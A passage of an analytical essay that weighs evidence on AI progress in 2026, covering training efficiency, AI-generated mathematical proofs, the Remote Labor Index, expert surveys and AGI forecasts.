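Kaplan's table points to the stage after pretraining, particularly reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives a model problems with checkable answers, has it try each one many times, and adjusts the weights to favour whatever led to correct answers. Kaplan notes that the loss doesn't reflect this training, because developers measure it before this stage begins. The same pattern appears in Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

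Reinforcement learning also taught models to make use of longer reasoning. Epoch AI warns that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects can't be cleanly separated. Models may also differ in how well they use the extra room to reason. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that such differences could explain why OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend in 2026 while the Capabilities Index and METR's own index did not.

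Better algorithms are the other source. Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly developers were learning to do more with the same computing power *F*, using

*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*

where *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models that Meta had trained by the same recipe at different sizes, which gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* then rose by 0.297 a year. So the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability shrank by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, every year. With no growth in computing power at all, ability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the actual rate.

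The estimate is very uncertain because *k* comes from only three families of four models each. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a lower figure for pretraining alone. Patel and Han trained small models with each year's public methods on each year's public text, from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, that is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling every year. The experiment used small models, easy tests and only published methods, and left out reinforcement learning, so the rate inside the companies could be much higher. The result suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress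 is better data. Developers could learn to choose and clean text better even if they ran short of new text, as people feared in 2024.

Kaplan said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This is the strongest evidence that the gains didn't come mainly from bigger training runs. An Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Outside estimates for GPT-4, from 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so some of the best models of 2026 used at most about five times as much. The largest models, such as Mythos, may well have used more. Kaplan also said that outsiders have usually overestimated the size of Anthropic's training runs. If so, studies that relied on those estimates attributed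 too much of the progress to computing power and too little to algorithms.

### Naam's case for diminishing returns

The writer and futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is advancing incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology. But in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) disputes that this progress will become an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better successor more quickly than the last generation did. Naam estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as current data suggest just to sustain itself.

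The argument is that developers have kept progress on trend by spending exponentially more on chips, researchers and electricity. Meanwhile, each advance is harder to find than the last, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the existing pace. Impressive figures, such as the amount of code that AI writes, correspond to much smaller gains in the speed of research. In September, Naam saw no sign of acceleration in the measurements.

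Most of this fits the evidence above. Under the Chinchilla law, halving the remaining avoidable loss takes 91 times as much computation. At Ho and colleagues' central rate, better algorithms alone would make up for that in very roughly two and a half years, provided researchers keep finding them. A trend line can also stay straight because AI speeds up research while research gets harder.

The point about acceleration has held up less well. OpenAI's data on its loss and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had inside access to the company, both appeared two months later. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that abilities at Anthropic have been advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and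 that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If nostalgebraist and gw are right, both speedups are one-off gains from reinforcement learning and overdue pretraining, and Naam's picture of a weak loop still stands.

Naam's case does not support the claim that progress has already slowed, but it does describe how a slowdown could happen. If the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, the pace of progress depends on spending, which cannot grow exponentially for ever. Greenblatt expected growth in computing power to start slowing around 2029, and AI progress could then slow too, even if the methods themselves have no inherent limit.

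## What AI systems do in research and paid work

Research and paid work give AI systems problems without an answer key, whereas the designers of exams and ARC games know the solutions. Nobody knew the answers to the open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026, and a client who hires a freelancer supplies only a brief. The results are harder to interpret than test scores, because people choose the problems and often help with the work. But they are harder to attribute to practice on similar questions, and in mathematics, specialists can judge whether the ideas in an answer are new.

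### The code in the Unique Games proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most famous open questions in theoretical computer science, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

Suppose you must give each city on a road map one of a fixed set of colours. Every road has a rule that pairs off the colours at its two ends, so the colour of either city determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, you can find it quickly by picking a colour for one city, following the roads, and starting again with another colour if you reach a contradiction. If the best colouring obeys only 99% of the rules, this method can fail, because following a single road whose rule should be broken can give the wrong colour to every city beyond it. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, with enough colours,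 it is then NP-hard to find a colouring that obeys even 1% of the rules. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that if the conjecture is true, then for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than one of the main approximation methods.

Researchers usually prove results like this by translating a problem they know to be hard into a map with rules for its roads. They encode each value in the original problem as a long, redundant string and turn spot checks on the strings into those rules. One check, a noise test, compares two entries whose positions differ by a small random amount. In a valid string, the two should nearly always agree. The proof depends on finding a code that suits the test.

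Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for years, looked at OpenAI's paper the day it came out. In messages that Aaronson published, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively and unlike either the "long code" or the "short code" that specialists knew. She found the paper almost unreadable and had to ask OpenAI's model Astra for a clear statement of what the code achieves. Astra pieced one together from claims all over the paper.

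Such a code is a general recipe rather than a single object, so it seems fair to call it a new concept. But it fits into a familiar plan, and researchers on these problems also invent codes. An article on the Chinese site Huxiu, *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (虎嗅网, 2026), reports that Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students rushed out a 95-page paper in September after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof. They proved a weaker relative of the conjecture, also using a new error-correcting code, after Minzer had spent seven years on related questions. OpenAI's system therefore showed the same sort of inventiveness as leading specialists and proved a stronger result.

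A good concept is also useful in cases its inventor did not have in mind. It is too early to know whether this code will be useful in such cases. The day after the release, Aaronson thought no human had yet understood the proof.

### A faster way to connect a network

A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using links with the smallest total length, as when joining a group of towns with the least cable. One simple method always finds it by going through the links from shortest to longest and keeping each one that joins two parts not yet connected. But sorting the links takes extra time, and for decades researchers looked for a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

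The best earlier non-randomized method was slower by only a factor that stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist, and a randomized method had already removed that factor. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that removes it without randomness. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers checked the argument and then made it simpler and clearer. Moshkovitz had spent about two years on the same problem.

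The result has almost no practical value, but the statement is good evidence of where the ideas came from, since researchers seldom give away credit for solving a famous problem. The statement is weaker evidence of what kind of ideas they were, because an algorithm can be new if it contains a new concept or if it uses old ones ingeniously.

### Proofs that recombine known ideas

Experts raised this question about AI mathematics well before the autumn. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with a counterexample. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes this as the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and notes that it used ideas from a distant field, though human mathematicians substantially improved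 on it within weeks. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used existing tools, apparently for the first time on this problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model had invented nothing fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician".

The Erdős result bears directly on far analogy. A mathematician who uses one field's tools on another field's problem usually has to notice that the two share a structure. The result is therefore some of the best evidence that a model can find such a match unprompted. It isn't conclusive, because a model that has read most of published mathematics might instead have tried one tool after another until something worked.

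The mathematician Timothy Gowers considered the same doubt in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*. He wrote that when a model's argument looks clever, a closer look often turns up precedents, so people can still just about tell themselves that models only put existing knowledge together. He added that quite a lot of perfectly good human mathematics also puts existing knowledge together. A definition of originality that excludes recombining known ideas would therefore exclude that work too.

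In August, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models had solved nearly all of their most famous problems by finding counterexamples. He also argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would produce a flood of results. He expected the picture to change quickly, and it did. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, and several of the biggest results since then have not been counterexamples. In October, OpenAI found a method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps, where the previous record was about *n*^2.37. In November it proved that no method can have a smaller exponent, the result that most surprised Aaronson (2026) in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. An example can't establish this, because the proof has to cover every possible method.

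Another November result combines old and new methods. The determinant and the permanent are two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, and their formulas are the same except that the determinant has some minus signs. Computers calculate determinants quickly. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that they cannot calculate permanents quickly, at least by adding and multiplying. Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of his conjecture on the same day. On a first reading, Aaronson found that both proofs compress the computation in some highly nontrivial way and then finish with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor made famous in the nineteenth century, means constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Neither proof used Geometric Complexity Theory, an elaborate research programme developed for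 a closely related question.

Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, credits OpenAI's October papers with "some tremendous ideas", but says that they are atrociously written and that some are wrong. He adds that they made very little progress on the central problems of the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures connecting number theory with the study of symmetry. The programme is one of the great examples of comparison between distant subjects. People proposed these connections and have spent more than half a century trying to prove them.

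The famous results of the autumn all answer questions that people had already asked. Proposing a definition or conjecture that reorganises a subject would be stronger evidence of concept formation than proving an existing conjecture. Mark Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that deciding which questions matter will remain a human job. He allows that AI may help to propose questions, but argues that a machine cannot decide what matters "to *us*". That could be true even of a machine that formed concepts better than any person, so his argument is not a claim about what AI can do.

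### Why checkable answers help

Many of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every step. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. No one will read all of it, but mathematicians need only read the statement of the theorem and trust the checker for the rest.

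The checker matters even more while a system is searching. A model can make a thousand bad guesses for every good one because the checker rejects the bad ones with little computation. Checkable problems also suit reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress. Informal proofs can't be checked this way. The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts and corrected 14 others because of sign errors, 虎嗅网 reports.

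The Unique Games proof may be an example of the kind of hypothesis-making that Larson thought machines lacked, because it is hard to count as either deduction or induction, the only two kinds of inference he thought they could do. Once the code is defined, the rest is deduction, but the system first had to come up with a code that might work, which it could not have deduced from the conjecture. The code was not a generalisation from earlier codes either, if Moshkovitz is right about how little it resembles them.

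A mathematician looks for an idea from which an unproved statement would follow, and can then confirm with certainty that it does. This is not quite abduction either, because it does not start from a puzzling fact such as the motions of the planets. Copernicus could not confirm his model with that certainty. It did not predict the planets' positions much better than the old one, and astronomers argued about it for decades.

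The Erdős result resembles the Copernicus case in one respect, which is that the model found an answer experts had not taken seriously enough to look for. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true. On this evidence, Larson was wrong that programs cannot produce any new hypotheses. Mathematics cannot settle whether they can explain puzzling facts about the world, where no checker exists.

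In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) expects AI to have trouble with work that lacks quick, clear feedback. He notes that mathematics, programming and weather forecasting all have plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. A cancer treatment, however, may take years to show whether it works, and writing has no clear standard. He argues that because people apply AI first where feedback is best, the remaining problems are those where intelligence is worth less. If he is right, AI systems should improve much more slowly at work that only a person can judge.

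### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test AI agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, product design, video, game development and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

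| When | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, but 38 of 240 projects is 15.8%, and no whole number of projects out of 240 gives 16.1%.) The November figures come from Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

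The best result rose from 6 projects to 99 in thirteen months. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the Center for AI Safety also gave the July models stronger software to work with. The measure also makes progress look abrupt. An agent whose work is nearly as good as the professional's on every project scores zero, and a modest improvement could then bring it up to the professional's standard on many projects at once. Still, the rate has kept climbing on projects that have no answer key and are judged by people. This counts against a strong version of Mukunda's argument, although nobody knows how much practice on checkable problems contributed to the gains.

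The failures of 2025 were often basic. Agents delivered files that would not open, or an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes. In one set of architectural images, the house looked different from one view to the next. Many other submissions were complete but looked like a beginner's work. The agents did best at editing audio, making images such as logos, writing reports and drawing simple charts. Even with the rate at 41.3%, evaluators preferred the professional's work in almost six projects out of ten.

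The range of trades is as important as the rate in judging generality. A system that can handle only what it has practised should do badly on projects that have so little in common. But each project on the index begins after a client has decided what to make and written a brief, so Roitblat could fairly say that a person has already framed the problem. The index also covers only work that a freelancer can deliver as files. It does not test whether an agent can find clients, work out what they want or keep them happy.

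### Research inside AI companies

Mukunda cites Anthropic's figure that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company's engineers merge. By September 2026 the share was over 90%, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October.

Writing code is different from deciding what to build. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The difference between 90% and 26% fits Roitblat's view that people still do most of the framing, but the rise from under 1% in six months suggests that the human share can shrink quickly. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, so the exact level depends on which work those models classified as led by Claude.

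OpenAI and Google have published the length of the tasks that their models complete in real work inside each company. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these figures with estimates from benchmarks, all at a success rate of 80%. The benchmark estimates are models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, converted into METR time horizons.

| Estimate | Multiple of OpenAI's figure | Multiple of Google's figure |
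|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| Benchmark estimate for the best model on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The second row implies that OpenAI's central figure is about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. These times are short for systems that prove famous conjectures, but 80% success is a demanding standard. If success declined with task length as it did for GPT-5 in METR's tests, a model that completes 80% of 12-minute tasks would complete half of 68-minute tasks and some that take a day.

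The first row is the fairest comparison. The ratios in the second row are much larger partly because they compare one company's model with the best model from any company. The estimate of 26.7 hours is also well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR had warned that its tasks are unreliable. If the companies' figures are based on how long employees who know the code take, while METR's are based on newcomers, the same work would count as shorter in the companies' figures, which would explain part of the gap.

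One of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure to convert. This is plausible, but it partly supports the essay's case against forecasts that rely on such conversions.

Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The Remote Labor Index gives this some support, since Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how that lead translates into task length, because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

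The last objection is that employees presumably sometimes make requests that no one could fulfil or that lack necessary information, whereas METR removes such problems from its tests. If 10% of requests are impossible, a model must succeed at 89% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. On the curve METR fitted to GPT-5, this alone would make the 80% horizon 2.4 times shorter. With 15% impossible it would be 5.7 times shorter, and with 19% the effect would account for the whole 33-fold gap. At 20% or more, even a perfect system would have no 80% horizon. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the share of impossible requests, which is hard to measure.

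Naam is probably still right about the direction. METR itself found that success rates drop when people judge the work as a whole, and real work has many unstated requirements. The figures are a good reason to distrust forecasts that turn benchmark scores into months of independent work, but they are not evidence that progress has stopped. Naam says that OpenAI's internal task length grew between June and October, though far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

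### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published ten tasks in Marcus's newsletter. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel, going beyond the literal text.
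3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
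8. Write screenplays that could win an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries that shift a paradigm and could win a Nobel Prize, again on the same terms.
10. Convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses the bet, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he loses. At those stakes, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

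The bet has more than a year to run. Evidence from 2026 has strengthened Brundage's side most on the fourth and tenth tasks. The best models now play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than the typical person who finishes them, though those games are far simpler than most commercial ones. AI systems also write very long proofs of their own in Lean, which is close to converting other people's proofs into Lean.

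Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win, so he needs at least one of the three that call for prize-winning work. The ninth looks like his best chance, because AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and Marcus could argue that answering a famous question does not shift a paradigm. If the ninth task counts but AI fails to produce prize-worthy books and screenplays, Brundage would still need all seven of the other tasks. Several of those require AI never to invent a fact or leave a bug, and the companies' own figures suggest that reliability is still their models' main weakness.

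## What researchers and forecasters believe

Researchers base their opinions about AI largely on test results, published papers and their own use of the models. Their opinions add only a little for a reader who has already weighed those results, and giving them more weight would count the same evidence twice. Opinions add most when they draw on information that isn't public. Employees of AI companies often have such information, but they also have a financial stake in the answer.

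### The AAAI survey

Critics of scaling often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025). Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The question was about the ceiling claim, not the slowdown claim, so someone who expected AGI within five years could still have answered "very unlikely" if they thought reaching it would require a new method.

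Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. AAAI's panel worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as OpenAI was introducing its first reasoning models. If "scaling" meant more pretraining, later results favour the majority view, since OpenAI's largest gains came from later stages of training. If it included reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, the majority view looks much weaker after 2026, though it could still prove true. Many people at the time had pretraining in mind. TechFinitive's *Today’s large language models may never be good enough* quotes Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a panel member, who told New Scientist that "the benefits of scaling in the conventional sense had plateaued".

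Some of the panel's reasons have held up better than others. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the reasons included poor long-term planning, weak causal reasoning, and the lack of continual learning and structured memory for past events. To finish ARC-AGI-3, a model has to plan and work out cause and effect, at least in a small world. Continual learning is still largely missing.

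The AAAI survey had a small, self-selected sample of 475 respondents. About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research laboratory, and about a fifth were students. AAAI's *AI Action Plan RFI Response* (2025) puts its membership at over 8,000, so even if every respondent was a member, fewer than 6% of members took part. With a random sample of 475, the 76% would be accurate to within about four percentage points. Researchers can't calculate such a margin for volunteers, because the people who didn't respond may think differently.

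Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body. The 76% may therefore be a share of fewer than 475 people, although TechFinitive applies it to all 475.

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most AAAI members thought human-level AI would need a heavy dose of symbolic AI, an older approach. In AAAI's figures, 61.8% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons at a human level. That is about 160 people, or a third of all respondents. Respondents chose their topics, and 79% of those who chose this one said it was relevant to their own research. It is also unclear what "half" would mean. When a language model writes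 a short Python program and runs it, almost all of the computation is neural, but the program may do all of the exact reasoning.

University researchers have less to gain from optimism than company employees do, but they also see less of the leading models, which, as AAAI notes, do not come from universities. The survey answers were more than 20 months old by December 2026. When respondents gave them, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam was in single digits. Some of the 76% have probably changed their minds since, but only a new survey would show how many.

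### The Stanford AI100 panel

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, published its third report on 10 November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve main conclusions. The first is that scaling produced the chief advances of the past five years but is now running into shortages of data and computing power. The panel thinks this is shifting frontier work towards reasoning and towards using more computation for each answer.

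Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the study's panel sees a shortage of new, high-quality data and considers the computation for leading models too expensive. The panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more.

The panel concludes that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if that pace continues, although its headline sounds like a claim that AI has stalled. The panel therefore describes a change in where progress comes from, which fits Kaplan's account of Anthropic's training runs better than it fits OpenAI's renewed gains from pretraining in 2026. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), which also grew out of AI100, likewise describes AI as continuing to advance rapidly.

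Constantin also quotes the panel's view that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its benefits do not yet show up in economic statistics or company returns. A technology can improve quickly while its investors lose money. But if Naam is right that the pace of progress depends on ever more spending, poor returns could eventually slow it.

The panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. OpenAI had released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture five weeks earlier, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved the same month. We should not treat the AI100 and AAAI reports as independent opinions, because they share contributors. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired the AI100 panel, had also served on AAAI's, and Peter Norvig, another AI100 panellist, had contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI.

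### Three critics and the results of 2026

Chollet has revised his expectations at least twice. In a 2024 interview he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by several years, partly because language models drew attention and talent away from other ideas. That December, after o3's results on ARC-AGI-1, he wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

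When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Chollet guessed that a leading model would master it in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. GPT-6 Astra did so in a little over five months, if the score with the adapter counts. Chollet said progress had been about twice as fast as he expected and that its speed would surprise a lot of people. ARC Prize, in a post he reviewed, called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

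His condition about targeting makes the error hard to interpret. Either general ability grew faster than he expected or companies trained harder for this kind of game, and outsiders cannot tell which. His complaint that the field was set back is even harder to test, because it depends on what researchers would have discovered without language models. But Astra's success makes it less plausible that the field spent those years on a dead end.

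In *GPT-5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* (2025), Gary Marcus repeated a journalist's remark that people online had named the day of GPT-5's disappointing launch "Gary Marcus Day". According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he argued in December that language models were useful but would probably never bring the revolution their developers had promised, though AGI could.

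Nine months later, Marcus wrote "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", which a forum user quotes in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*. He called Astra "pretty impressive" and accepted reports that it was a genuine advance. He also found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models. He regarded its robustness as the open question.

Marcus deserves part of the credit he claims. He had argued for years that capable systems would need symbols, and Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games are full of them. But he also expected deep learning to supply very little of what trustworthy AI needs, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, Astra learned to write this shorthand in training. If OpenAI turns out to have built in a separate symbolic component, his case will be much stronger. His question about robustness is a good one because people can answer it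 by measuring how often the system fails at ordinary work. Judging by the figures that OpenAI and Google have published, it still seems to fail often.

Mitchell's change of view shows more in her research than in any announcement. In 2021 she wrote that no AI system was anywhere close to humanlike abstraction, but the ConceptARC study she co-wrote found that models often use the intended concept. She and her co-authors still argue that high scores can make models look more humanlike than they are. Their study did not cover Astra or its rivals, so it is not her verdict on them.

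### Disagreements about the word

Some of the loudest disagreements of autumn 2026 were about whether to call the new systems artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-6 Astra too good*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the entry to a "new era of artificial general intelligence". ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. The consultancy Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that AGI had arrived.

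Forrester divides AGI into four stages and is referring only to the first, "competent" AGI. A system at that stage works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, carries out connected tasks over several days, and notices gaps in its knowledge but doesn't reliably fill them. Few people would call that general intelligence, because it is limited to a specific domain. ARC Prize, by contrast, requires a system to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person does, so a machine that could learn every job in the economy but needed ten times as much practice as a person would not qualify as AGI.

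Forrester and ARC Prize can agree on everything Astra has done and still give opposite answers about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently. Replacing "AGI" with each side's description can show whether they disagree about more than the word. Forrester does not claim that Astra can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person, and ARC Prize has no obvious reason to deny that Astra can work for days under supervision. That leaves the factual question of how efficiently Astra learns outside small games with fixed rules.

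Whether current methods can reach AGI also depends on how AGI is defined. They have reached or nearly reached Forrester's first stage, but it is still unclear whether they can meet ARC Prize's standard.

### Patel, Erdil and the date of automation

In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had progressed in mathematics.

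Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

The gap between 2030 and 2040 exaggerates their disagreement, because the two dates are for different events. AI could match the best experts years before it takes over all work, especially if full automation includes physical jobs that require robots. A 20% chance before 2029 is also compatible with a much higher chance by the end of 2030. But they do seem to disagree about the facts, particularly about how soon AI will take over AI research.

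Patel's inference from mathematics is reasonable, but it depends largely on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. Some AI research is similar because it has clear-cut results, such as whether a program runs or a training method lowers the loss. But large experiments take time and scarce computing power, so someone has to judge which ones are worth running. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests they looked at useful, which suggests that models were still weak at this kind of judgement in November. Patel's inference would be stronger if models were improving as quickly at choosing research questions as they are at answering them.

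The outcome of a single forecast will not settle this disagreement. Suppose someone who shares Patel's view gives a 60% chance to the event that Erdil puts at 20%. If it hasn't happened by 2029, the result favours Erdil by only two to one, since Erdil gave that outcome an 80% chance and the other forecaster gave it 40%. If it has happened, the result favours the other forecaster by three to one. We would need many such forecasts to tell who is the better judge.

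Even forecasts averaged across thousands of experts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it was 69 years later. In a similar survey the year before, the first date was 2060, although that survey drew on researchers from two publication venues instead of six.

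Bets and forecasts are more useful when both sides would agree on whether the outcome had happened. Marcus and Brundage tried to ensure this by listing specific tasks instead of betting on the arrival of AGI.
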